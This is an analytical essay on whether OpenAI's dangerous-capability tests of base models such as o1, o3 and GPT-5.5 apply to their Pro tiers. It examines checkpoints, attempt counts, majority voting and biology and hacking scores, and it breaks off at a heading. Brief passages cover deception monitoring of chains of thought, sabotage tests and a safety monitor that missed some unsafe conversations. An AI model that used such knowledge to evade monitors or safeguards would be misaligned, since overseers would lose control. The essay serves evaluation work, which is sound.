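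The authors saw cost as the main obstacle. For example, they had accidentally spent $6,000 on one benchmark. They expected funders to be willing to pay, and reported early interest from people in policy and technical work. One commenter objected that a safety test can also serve as a capability test, and worried that the team would be doing unpaid work for the US military. Another thought that companies under commercial pressure would release dangerous models anyway, and that only legislation would change this.

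The proposal also has a technical limitation that the authors didn't discuss. Outsiders can only test the public version of a model, which refuses some dangerous requests and sits behind OpenAI's classifiers. If GPT-5.4 Pro did badly on a virology test, it might have done so because it refused the questions. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a version without the final safety training, as OpenAI did for deep research. An outside team could measure how much help a customer can get from a Pro tier on the day it goes on sale, but it would need OpenAI's cooperation to find out how much help the model would give if the safeguards failed.

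## Which versions the o1 and o3 cards tested

Neither the o1 card nor the o3 card contains test results for a Pro tier. If o1-pro and o3-pro inherited a safety assessment, it was the one for o1 and o3. The value of that assessment depends on which versions of those models OpenAI tested and how far below the danger thresholds they scored. OpenAI ran its most important o1 tests on a checkpoint that one of its employees described as weaker than the released model, but the results were fairly far below the rating that would have blocked the release. For o3, OpenAI ran those tests on the launch candidate, which scored close to the High threshold in biology.

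### The checkpoint behind o1's scores

In the o1 card, OpenAI compared o1 with o1-preview, which it had released three months earlier. On most of the dangerous-capability tests, the full model was level with the preview or behind it:

| Test | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 50% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges, college level | 25% | 13% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 16% | 13% |
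| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 41.3% | 40.9% |
| MLE-bench (machine learning competitions) | 37% | about 24% |
| BioLP-Bench (laboratory protocols) | 36% | 33–34% |

In the capture-the-flag hacking challenges, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. The MLE-bench score is the share of competitions in which the model won at least a bronze medal, given ten attempts.

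Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, noticed the drop on launch day and guessed that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or cut its thinking time. Mowshowitz, who thought o1 was clearly better than o1-preview, wrote in his first draft that he flatly did not believe the autonomy results. Roon, the OpenAI employee, attributed the low Preparedness scores to the earlier checkpoint, which "does not follow instructions as well".

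This explanation fits the card. OpenAI attributed most of the gap on the hacking challenges to o1-preview following instructions better, and poor instruction-following is the weakness Roon described. OpenAI also disclosed that the model in the Preparedness tests was "near-final" and that the production model's numbers might differ. Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI hadn't found time to say the card was out of date is therefore a little unfair. But a reader would not have guessed from "near-final" that the released model was noticeably stronger.

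The comparison also favored o1-preview. At least for the persuasion tests, OpenAI had replaced its original results from a near-final o1-preview with results from the released version, so it was comparing a finished o1-preview with an unfinished o1.

Mowshowitz extended his complaint to the results on refusals and jailbreaks. Roon's explanation covered only the Preparedness tests, and OpenAI did not name the checkpoint it used for the refusal tests in its December 5 card. Mowshowitz's criticism is well supported for the dangerous capability results but only a suspicion for the refusal and jailbreak results. OpenAI (2025) named its checkpoints in the o3-mini card eight weeks later.

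The o1 card's Preparedness scores probably understate what o1-pro could do, because o1 used less compute than o1-pro and, if Roon was right, the tested checkpoint was also weaker than the released o1. OpenAI published nothing to show how large the gap is.

### Other versions under the name o1

Some of the other results in the o1 card came from o1-preview. To look for deception, OpenAI had GPT-4o read the chains of thought and answers to about 100,000 synthetic ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI reported that 0.17% of "o1's responses" were deceptive, but o1-preview had generated them. OpenAI also used o1-preview to test the summaries of the chain of thought that ChatGPT shows to users. It reasoned that the results would carry over because o1 used the same summarizer.

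Outside testers didn't have the final model either. METR tested an earlier checkpoint. The US and UK AI safety institutes wrote in their joint report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) that they had assessed a pre-deployment version and that an updated one might give different findings. OpenAI did not include the institutes' results in the card.

The released o1 may also have changed after launch. StrongReject is a jailbreak test that scores how safe a model stays against the most effective attacks. On this test, o1 scored 0.72 in the December 2024 card, worse than o1-preview's 0.84, but 0.97 in the o3 card four months later. OpenAI explained that comparison values came from the latest versions of its models and might "vary slightly" from the launch figures, but this increase was large. OpenAI may have improved o1, or it may have changed the test, since GPT-4o's score also rose between the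 o1 and o3-mini cards. Because o1-pro reached the API in March 2025, between the two measurements, readers could not tell which score applied to it.

### METR's tests of o1

METR gave o1 tasks that take many steps on a virtual computer. With a simple scaffold, o1 did worse than a model that was already public. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having the system choose among six options at each step. OpenAI reported that with the adapted scaffold, o1 did better than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done with the simple one, and about as well as humans given two hours per task.

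Choosing among six options is similar to what a Pro tier may do, so this is some of the best evidence in the o1 card that a heavier scaffold can change o1's results. METR made other changes to the scaffold at the same time, so the evidence doesn't show how much choosing among options contributed.

Even after these changes, METR estimated that about 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly. At that rate, an agent that fails 60 of 100 tasks would have 42 spurious failures. Fixing their causes could raise its successes from 40 to as many as 82, although some of the repaired runs would probably fail for other reasons.

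METR gave more reasons not to treat its result as an upper limit. A little work on the scaffold had already raised the score significantly, and METR didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. The model also solved a task that METR had never seen a public model solve, in which the agent must figure out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by experimenting.

Mowshowitz thought this was the most important part of the card. He wouldn't have been surprised if o1, and especially o1 pro, soon matched humans given four hours or more. He assumed that METR had tested the released o1. According to OpenAI's description, it hadn't, but his mistake strengthens his point, since the released model was supposedly better. METR's *Evaluation reports*, a list of its published evaluations, dates the full o1 report to January 31, 2025, eight weeks after the model's release, and the o3 report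 to the day o3 came out.

### How much room o1 had

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated o1 Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It rated o1 Low for cybersecurity and for model autonomy, which covers skills such as acquiring resources and improving AI systems. o1-preview had received the same ratings. The group rated a version of o1 without the final safety training, then gave the released version the same ratings as a precaution.

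o1 was therefore two levels below High, the rating that would have blocked its release, in cybersecurity and autonomy, and one level below it in the other two areas.

OpenAI's o1-pro could probably have reached Medium rather than Low in autonomy. On January 31, 2025, eight weeks after o1 came out, OpenAI rated o3-mini, a small and fast model, Medium in this area because it was better at coding and research engineering. It was the first OpenAI model to get that rating. Mowshowitz also thought o1 might belong in Medium in more areas, but he would have been surprised if it belonged in High. A second Medium rating would have affected the card's accuracy, but it wouldn't have stopped the release.

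The published evidence suggests a large margin in cybersecurity. o1 solved 13% of the professional challenges, where a challenge counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. Months later, OpenAI tested o1 on two simulated computer networks for the o3 card, and o1 could not break into either one, with or without hints.

o1's score looks closest to the top in persuasion. Human judges rated its arguments as more persuasive than a randomly chosen human argument about 80–90% of the time, and OpenAI treated 95% as clearly superhuman. But more reasoning doesn't seem to explain the score. GPT-4o, which has no chain of thought, scored in the same range, and in a separate test of short political messages people slightly preferred GPT-4o's to o1's. There is little reason to think o1-pro would have reached High on persuasion.

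Keeping the CBRN rating below High depended more on judgment. Biology experts compared answers from o1 without its safety training with answers written by other experts. They preferred o1's answers for accuracy 75% of the time and for how easy they were to carry out in a laboratory 80% of the time. OpenAI still kept the rating at Medium because non-experts lack hands-on laboratory skills. That reason would apply to o1-pro too. Experts also tried to get help with new chemical and biological weapons in 34 scenarios, and rated 22 scenarios Medium risk, 12 Low and none High.

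### The lower-bound warning

OpenAI called the o1 results a lower bound, even though it had used custom training, scaffolds and prompts to try to test the "worst known case". It repeated the warning in its next cards. In the o3-mini card, it wrote that longer runs and other scaffolds "are likely to" bring out behavior beyond what it had seen. In the o3 card, it went back to the weaker "could", but added, in its discussion of the hacking results, that better elicitation could "substantially" increase performance.

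Mowshowitz replied that a lower bound is the wrong kind of evidence, because deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound. His logic is right, but no test can establish a strict upper bound, so evaluators have to use the margin below the threshold instead.

### What OpenAI tested for the o3 card

OpenAI published the o3 card on April 16, 2025. The copy on its newer safety website is dated March 1, 2024, which can't be right, since OpenAI had not yet released even o1-preview. On April 24, 2026, OpenAI added a section to this copy about whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. The section doesn't mention o3-pro, which OpenAI had been selling for ten months. It reports that monitoring generally works better when a model reasons for longer, so a Pro tier that does this might be easier to oversee.

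OpenAI was clearer about versions for o3 than it had been for o1. It ran tests during training and on intermediate checkpoints, then ran final automated tests on the "launch candidates". It also tested "helpful-only" versions, which it had trained to answer even unsafe requests. The automated results therefore don't have the problem that Roon described. Some outside testers, including METR, used earlier versions. METR put o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, meaning that the model completes about half of the tasks that take humans that long.

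Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, ran some sabotage tests only once and could not get results for o3 on others.

For a Pro tier, it also matters how hard o3 was reasoning during the tests and how many attempts it had. OpenAI gave the following details in its descriptions of the main tests:

| Test | o3's result | Attempts | Reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology question sets | Above some expert baselines and below others | Not stated | Not stated |
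| Hacking challenges | 89% high school, 68% college, 59% professional | Credit if any of 12 succeeded | Not stated |
| Simulated networks | Solved neither without a partial solution | Credit if any of 12 succeeded | Not stated |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71% for the helpful-only version | Average of 4 | Not stated |
| Copying OpenAI engineers' code changes | 44% | Not stated | Not stated |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Far below the full payout | 1 | High |
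| PaperBench (reproducing AI research) | 18% | 1 | High |

For o3, OpenAI confirmed the high reasoning setting only for two tests of AI self-improvement and, in a label, for a multilingual test of general knowledge. If it ran the biology tests at a lower setting, the results may not show the best that ordinary o3 could do, and they would be even further from showing what o3-pro could do. The descriptions in the o1 card don't give a reasoning setting for any dangerous-capability test.

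However, OpenAI scored one test in the o1 card in a way that resembles a Pro tier. It reported "cons@32" on multiple-choice questions from its job interviews. OpenAI did not define the term, but it usually means the most common answer out of 32. OpenAI therefore had a simple way to test its models with parallel answers, and could have used it on biology questions too.

### How much room o3 had

o3 was below High in every area, but the distance varied a lot.

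In AI self-improvement, the margin looks wide. o3 did well on well-specified coding tasks and nearly perfectly on OpenAI's interview problems, but OpenAI found that it did badly on tasks closer to real research. On PaperBench, o3 scored 18%, below o1's 23%.

Cybersecurity is harder to judge. On the professional hacking challenges, o3 scored 59%, compared with 13% for o1 and 21% for o3-mini. OpenAI changed a small part of the test between evaluations, but it attributed the gain to better tool use and to the models making better use of long runs. It said that o3 did not do well enough on these challenges to reach High, but it did not say what score would have been enough.

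The simulated networks are better evidence of a margin. In the more realistic one, a model starts with access to a single computer at a small online retailer and has to reach sensitive data in cloud storage. OpenAI ran this scenario 30 times without help and 30 times with hints, and reported that no model solved it either way. If o3 had a 10% chance of success on each run, 30 failures in a row would happen about 4% of the time. A Pro tier that picks the best of several complete attempts gains nothing when all of them fail. A Pro tier could still do better than o3 if the extra compute improved its choices during an attempt, as METR's scaffold may have done for o1.

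The security company Pattern Labs found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges and 7 of 13 medium ones, but none of the 4 hard ones. It concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

The models came closest to the High threshold in biology. OpenAI wrote that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would be a High capability. It expected models to reach that threshold "in the near future". OpenAI had also become less confident about what would stop a novice. It wrote in the o1 card that models "cannot replace" laboratory skills, changed this to "cannot yet replace" in the o3-mini card, and left the reassurance about non-experts out of the biology summary in the o3 card.

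The scores support OpenAI's view that o3 was close:

- On questions about knowledge that scientists usually gain only through experience, every model OpenAI plotted except o3-mini beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%. None beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.
- On faulty laboratory protocols, only the helpful-only version of o3 with web access beat the median expert, who scored 42%. It was still below the experts' consensus of 54%.
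- On a set of detailed questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, helpful-only o3 could put together information on all five stages. OpenAI thought the test was close to the point where it could no longer distinguish between stronger models.

Web access alone raised the score of o3's launch version by 7 points on the first of these tests. A model's biology score can therefore change without new training, but this result doesn't show that extra reasoning compute would have the same effect.

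Before the launch, OpenAI deployed a second reasoning model that monitors conversations about biology and chemistry and can block answers. In a simulation on 309 unsafe conversations that red teamers had flagged, the monitor missed four. OpenAI cautioned that the simulation didn't cover attackers who change their approach after being blocked. OpenAI didn't say whether the monitor also covered o3-pro. If it did, it would have reduced the harm from a wrong capability rating.

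OpenAI did not publish a score at which o3 would have reached High in biology, so nobody outside the company can tell how many more points o3 needed. OpenAI described the gap as small, so biology is the area where it most needed results for o3-pro.

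## How extra reasoning compute raises test scores

Whether o3's results apply to o3-pro depends partly on how OpenAI scored each test. A Pro tier that makes several tries at each question has an advantage over a base model that gets one, but a base model that gets 12 tries and has to succeed only once already has much of that advantage.

### Many attempts with a perfect checker

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

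pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.10 and k = 12, this comes to about 72%, so a model that fails nine times out of ten will probably solve the task at least once in 12 attempts.

Making several attempts helps a user only if they can tell which one worked. Software tests can identify a working program, and a proof checker can identify a valid formal proof. With a perfect checker, pass@k is the success rate of someone who makes k attempts. It is also the upper limit on the success rate of any system that generates k answers and picks one.

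In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real software bugs. Their model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. By the formula, five attempts would have fixed 58% if every attempt at every bug had had a 15.9% chance of success. The actual gain was smaller, presumably because the model had a good chance on some bugs and almost none on many others.

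An average score from single attempts doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help. A model that scores 10% gains nothing from more attempts if it always solves the same 10 tasks out of 100, but it gains a lot if it has a 10% chance on every task.

### Majority voting

When nothing can verify an answer, a system can take a majority vote across several chains of thought. Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called self-consistency, in 2022. According to *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026), it is the most widely used way of choosing among parallel answers.

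If a question has two possible answers and an odd number of chains vote, the majority is right with probability equal to the sum of C(k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(k − i) over every i greater than k/2. Here C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i chains out of k. The formula gives these results:

| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
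| 70% | 84% | 98% |

With two possible answers, voting helps only if the model is right more often than wrong on that question. If it is wrong more often, voting makes it more consistently wrong.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win a vote. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and never gives the same wrong answer twice. The right answer wins a vote among five answers whenever it appears at least twice, which happens 66% of the time. Voting can therefore help a model that is usually wrong, as long as its wrong answers vary.

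All of this depends on the chains making at least partly independent errors, as *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) points out. If a model learned a false fact in training, every chain may repeat it, and voting won't correct the error.

Brown and colleagues also showed that voting can fall far short of a perfect checker. A small Llama model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of competition-style math problems in 100 attempts each, and to 98.4% in 10,000. But when they chose the final answer by voting or with a separate scoring model, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The model found right answers too rarely for either method to pick them out.

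### A model that chooses among its own answers

A system can also ask a model to read the candidate answers and pick the best. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the success rate of such a system into two factors: the chance that at least one candidate is right, and the chance of picking a right one when there is one.

In the earlier example, 12 attempts at p = 0.10 contain at least one right answer 72% of the time. If the model then recognizes a right answer half the time, the system succeeds in 36% of cases, more than three times as often as a single attempt. If the model chooses at random, the success rate is 10%, the same as for a single attempt, even though the user has paid for 12.

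Yang and colleagues had five low-cost reasoning models each write three answers and then pick one. In mathematics, accuracy rose by 4.0 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 7.7. But one model, Qwen3-Next, wrote at least one correct answer for 38 of the 60 problems and picked a correct one for only 30, one fewer than it had solved with a single attempt.

In programming, accuracy fell by 8.6 points, largely because the model often made no choice when selecting among its candidate programs. When the researchers kept the first available program in those cases, correct submissions rose from 376 to 437 out of 500. Choosing the program that passed the most example tests, which takes little compute, raised the total to 453. This was close to the maximum of 457, since the other 43 sets of candidates contained no correct program.

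This supports the earlier point that a homemade Pro tier works best on tasks with easily checked results.

A Pro tier that combines answers could score higher than pass@k. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that voting among answers and picking one both discard the useful parts of failed attempts, such as a correct intermediate step in a chain with a wrong conclusion. A model that reads all the chains and writes a new answer can use those parts, and may solve a problem that no single chain solved.

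### Longer reasoning and larger budgets

Giving a single chain of thought more tokens also helps, but often only up to a point. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), researchers forced a model to continue reasoning after it tried to stop. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that prolonged reasoning made models worse at some simple tasks.

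These results suggest why a company might use extra compute to run parallel chains. Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which one long chain eventually did worse than several shorter ones with the same total budget. The results don't show that o3-pro overthinks, because the extra reasoning OpenAI sells doesn't come from forcing a model to continue.

The best recent evidence on both methods comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the UK AI Safety Institute. The researchers gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than testers normally allow. They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run solved it.

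| Benchmark | Gain from a larger budget | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.3 points | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 points | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 points | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 points | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 points | 62.5% | 65.3% |

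Parallel runs helped most on the two sets of questions that models answered without tools, which are the closest of the five tests to OpenAI's biology question sets. On tasks that take many steps in a computer environment, each run needed a large share of the budget to make progress, so splitting the budget across runs helped much less.

However, these parallel gains are upper limits, because the researchers gave credit if any run was correct, while a Pro tier has to choose one answer without seeing the answer key. When they let a model submit repeatedly within one run on Humanity's Last Exam, its score rose 25.2 points if they told it whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points if they didn't.

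Newer models generally gained less from parallel runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. The evidence for this trend is thin, since it covers six models and only 12 FrontierMath problems. If the trend is real, o3-pro probably gained more from its extra compute than later Pro tiers do, because its base model is older, dating from April 2025.

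### Hacking tests

OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests already simulate a user who makes repeated attempts. For both the GPT-5 card and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in April 2026, OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the estimated chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. Finding the flag confirms that an attempt worked, so an attacker doesn't need good judgment to identify the successful one.

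The usual way to estimate pass@12 from 16 runs is to calculate the chance that 12 runs chosen at random include a success. One success in 16 gives 75% for a challenge, and two give 95%. OpenAI computes its metric "over the best set of rollouts", which may mean that one success earns full credit. Either way, a model gets most of the credit for a challenge it solves only occasionally.

If the base model solves a challenge in 10% of attempts, a Pro tier that ran ten complete attempts per request and always recognized a success would solve it in 65% of requests. The base model's pass@12 score would be higher, at 72%.

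An attacker can also send 12 requests to the Pro tier, for a total of 120 attempts. This makes a big difference for challenges that the base model almost never solves. If p = 0.01, pass@12 is 11% and pass@120 is 70%. But at o3-pro's launch prices, the attacker could run the base model 120 times for about the same money. Testers can cover this case by running the base model more often, without necessarily testing the Pro tier.

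Giving a model repeated attempts doesn't reproduce the effect of a Pro tier that makes better decisions within each attempt. If an attack takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the attack in about 12% of attempts. If parallel reasoning raises the success rate per step to 95%, the completion rate rises to about 36%.

There isn't much evidence that this happens in practice. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), researchers had a model propose several next actions on a website and take the most popular one. On one benchmark, the success rate rose from 38.8% to 43.2% with ten proposals, and 20 proposals did no better. On another, it fell from 22.6% with one proposal to 15.1% with 20, probably because proposals for the same action in different words split the vote. Yang and colleagues found that having a model compare several plans before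 acting didn't raise average success on computer tasks. OpenAI's method may work better than these simple ones.

OpenAI scores some hacking tests more strictly. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can find and exploit known kinds of weakness in web applications. OpenAI reports pass@1 over three runs to measure consistency, because an attacker who needs many tries spends more and is easier to detect. A Pro tier has more room to improve on the base model under this scoring. It could compare several plans on OpenAI's servers before sending anything to the target.

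### Token limits

Scores on long hacking tests also partly reflect the token limit if runs stop when they reach it. More attempts may not fix this, because twelve runs that stop too early can all fail on a task that a longer run would solve.

McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models, including o3, on 71 capture-the-flag challenges with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. All ten were still improving at the limit, and the institute also saw this with GPT-5.5. o3 could therefore do better on these challenges than its measured score, even without a Pro tier.

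A Pro tier might not score higher than its base model under the same token limit. If the limit covers all of the Pro tier's reasoning chains together, each chain gets fewer tokens and may stop earlier than the base model would. If the limit applies to each chain separately, the Pro tier gets more compute in total. Readers can compare the two scores only if the tester states which rule applies.

More compute helps with some kinds of security work more than others. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with spending per attempt. On BOTS v1, which tests defensive investigation, the best model used about a tenth as many tokens as some weaker ones.

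### Biology question sets

OpenAI doesn't describe its main biology scores as pass@k. In the GPT-5 card, it explains how it calculates the margin of error for pass@1, which suggests that these scores are the average accuracy of single answers. Pass@12 would make little sense for multiple-choice questions, because someone guessing at random among five options would pick the right one at least once in 12 tries 93% of the time, without learning which guess was right.

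A Pro tier could therefore raise scores a lot. OpenAI compares models with an expert consensus score of 80% on the questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge. If a model has a 70% chance of being right on every question, taking the most common of five answers would raise its score from 70% to at least 84%, above the consensus. If the model instead always answers the same 70% of questions correctly, voting leaves its score unchanged. A real model is probably somewhere in between, and GPT-5.5 Pro later passed 80%.

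The comparison with experts is another reason to pool the model's answers. If the consensus score combines several experts' judgments, as its name suggests, OpenAI is comparing a group of people with one answer from the model.

But extra compute can't supply a fact that a model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without web access. For most of them, more reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy. For example, o4-mini's accuracy barely changed when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. Some models made more errors because, after thinking longer, they guessed at questions they had previously declined to answer.

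Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit for questions whose answers a model can't work out by reasoning. If there are m equally likely answers and the trained model holds I bits of information about the right one, the chance of error is at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ m, no matter how long the model reasons or how many answers it compares. With 1,000 possible answers and no information, the error rate is at least about 90%.

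This limit applies only when the model relies on its own knowledge. When the researchers gave GPT-5 mini a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy on hard research questions from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without the tool, its accuracy did not change even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens.

Some questions in OpenAI's biology test sets ask for obscure facts that a person would normally learn from a specialist. Extra compute should help little with these unless the model can search the web. Other questions describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. More reasoning is more likely to help with these, because a model can often find the answer by eliminating possible causes. o3-pro could search the web in ChatGPT, so o3's scores without web access are a particularly poor guide to how o3-pro would perform.

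### When a base-model score is a safe proxy

A base model's result is a fairly safe proxy for its Pro tier's if testers gave the base model many attempts, success was easy to recognize, and the runs didn't end at a token limit. It's also fairly safe for pure recall questions without web access. It's unsafe when the model gets a single try at questions it gets right only some of the time, especially if the score is close to a danger threshold.

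| Test | How OpenAI scores it | Is the base-model score a safe proxy? |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges | pass@12 from 16 runs | Mostly, if token limits aren't the reason for failures |
| Simulated networks | In the GPT-5.5 card, at least one success in 16 runs | Less so, because better decisions add up over many steps |
| CVE-Bench | pass@1 over 3 runs | No |
| Obscure biology facts, without web access | Apparently single answers | Mostly |
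| Laboratory troubleshooting | Apparently single answers | Not near a threshold |

Testers can check doubtful cases cheaply by running the base model about ten times on each question. Scoring the most common answer to each question gives a rough low estimate of a Pro tier's score. For open-ended questions, pass@10 gives a high estimate, which no method of picking among the ten answers can beat. If the high estimate is well below the threshold, the Pro tier's score probably is too. If the low estimate is above the threshold, the base model's ordinary score is misleading. If the threshold falls between the two estimates, only a test of the Pro tier can settle the question.

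SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran each of its biology question sets ten times on gpt-5-thinking for the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI published the average scores, but scoring a vote across the same ten runs would have taken almost no extra work.

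## What tests of the Pro tiers have measured

Running a base model and its Pro tier on the same test directly measures what the extra compute adds. OpenAI has published a few such comparisons for dangerous-capability tests, mostly in the GPT-5.5 system card, and outsiders have reported some results on general benchmarks. On one biology test, the Pro setting raised GPT-5.5's score above that of a panel of experts. On the other tests with published numbers, it added at most seven points.

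### GPT-5.5 Pro on biology tests

In the April 2026 card, OpenAI lists seven biology tests and gives a Pro score in numbers for four of them:

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI's reference level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Below 80% | Below 80% | 81.67% | 80% (expert consensus) |
| Biochemistry knowledge | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% | A jump of 30% between models |
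| DNA sequence design | 12.82% | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |
| Protein-binding prediction | 3.46% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |

Pro passed the reference level only on the test of tacit knowledge, which scientists usually pick up from experience or from colleagues. A year earlier, o3 had come close to the experts on the same test. OpenAI reported Pro's score in one sentence under a chart that doesn't include Pro.

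The result is weaker than it looks because the margin is small and scores vary between runs. The 1.67-point margin would be a single answer on a set of 60 questions, but OpenAI doesn't say how many questions the set has. When SecureBio ran gpt-5-thinking ten times on each of five other biology question sets for the GPT-5 card, the standard deviation was between 1.3 and 3.2 points. If the tacit-knowledge test varies as much, GPT-5.5 Pro could easily score above 80% on one run and below it on the next.

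The other reason is how OpenAI counted refusals. Some questions are sensitive enough that the models decline to answer them in full. OpenAI therefore calculated two scores for each model in the chart, the original one and a higher one that treats every refusal as correct. It wrote that GPT-5.5 fell short of the experts "when we exclude refusals", which suggests GPT-5.5 reached 80% on the higher score. Pro's 81.67% appears right after that remark, so it is probably the original score, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this. If it is the higher score, Pro may not have beaten GPT-5.5.

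Outperforming the experts did not change the safeguards, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology. A result like that would have mattered more for o3-pro, which OpenAI sold as a version of a model rated below High.

Protein-binding prediction is an example of a test on which the underlying model solves too few problems for extra compute to help. The data cover 492 binding sites. If each site is one problem, the percentages mean that GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 17 problems in up to four attempts each, GPT-5.5 solved two and GPT-5.5 Pro solved none.

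On DNA design, the Pro setting scored 2.7 points higher than GPT-5.5. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model's design beats one from a free, standard tool, and even Pro's designs did so less than one time in five.

The card's text gives no Pro score for the three other biology tests, which cover virology troubleshooting, published laboratory protocols and unpublished ones. The missing protocol scores matter more than the virology one. OpenAI wrote that all the models it compared on published protocols scored below the expert consensus of 54%, so a Pro result could have shown whether the extra compute closes that gap. On virology, the models had already passed the median expert's 22.1%, so another point or two from Pro would have been less informative.

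The outside biology testers also worked with GPT-5.5. SecureBio assessed two pre-release checkpoints, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received one checkpoint close to the launch version and another with fewer refusals. OpenAI doesn't describe any of these as using the Pro setting. SecureBio found that the later checkpoint beat all of its human expert scores on question sets, so the base model outscored the experts on those tests without parallel compute.

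### The 30% trigger

The biochemistry result is the clearest measurement of a Pro setting's effect on a biology test. The questions cover general skills, such as predicting the products of chemical reactions, that are associated with the ability to do harm but don't directly lead to it. GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 points more than GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 6.94 points more than GPT-5.5, about five times the gain from the new model generation.

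That ratio warrants some caution. It is large partly because the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was so small, and OpenAI gives no margins of error for these scores. OpenAI also doesn't define the metric, "reward@4". If it means the best of four answers, the base model's score already reflects several tries at each question, and Pro's lead over a single GPT-5.5 answer would probably be larger.

OpenAI had decided in advance that a jump of 30% between models would call for further investigation. It doesn't specify whether it means 30 percentage points or a 30% relative rise. When it applied the rule to GPT-5.5, it compared the 1.35-point difference with the 30% limit, which suggests percentage points. Pro stays under the limit on either reading:

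| Comparison | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.35 | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro over GPT-5.5 | 6.94 | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro over GPT-5.4 Thinking | 8.29 | 26.8% |

Pro's score is below the trigger, but the margin depends on whether the trigger is read in percentage points or in relative terms. In percentage points, a model would have had to score about 61% to reach it, far more than Pro did. In relative terms, the limit was 40.3%, one point above Pro's score.

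The relative reading seems more sensible for a test with scores this low. Under the percentage-point reading, OpenAI would have had no obligation to investigate a model that went from 31% to 60%, nearly doubling its score. The trigger also compares each model with the previous one, so gains can add up without ever setting it off. Four relative rises of 25% in a row would multiply the original score by about 2.4.

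A Pro tier makes this problem a little worse. If OpenAI tests only base models, the published scores go from 30.97% to 32.32% and look almost flat, while customers who pay for Pro can use a system that scores 39.26%.

### gpt-5-thinking-pro in the GPT-5 card

OpenAI had run its biology tests on a Pro setting once before, for GPT-5 in August 2025. It presented the results in charts and gave no numbers for gpt-5-thinking-pro in the text. The text names the best model on three of the tests, and none of them is the Pro setting.

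OpenAI wrote that o3 was still the highest performer on the tacit-knowledge test and that none of the models it tested had reached the expert consensus. ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for a user, scored highest on published protocols with its web browsing switched on. On TroubleshootingBench, which is based on unpublished protocols, OpenAI named gpt-5-thinking the strongest model, one point ahead of o3.

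If OpenAI included the Pro setting in these rankings, parallel compute did not raise gpt-5-thinking above o3 on tacit knowledge and did not improve its TroubleshootingBench score at all. That would be good evidence for OpenAI's view that the ordinary model's results are a close proxy for Pro's. But the rankings may cover only the main models, in which case they provide no evidence about Pro.

The two cards would then show different results, with no visible gain in biology for GPT-5 and gains on three of four tests for GPT-5.5. OpenAI could have changed how the Pro setting combines its parallel chains in the eight months between the cards. The difference could also come from the tests, since the GPT-5 card does not include the biochemistry and DNA tests, where GPT-5.5 Pro gained most clearly.

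### Hacking tests

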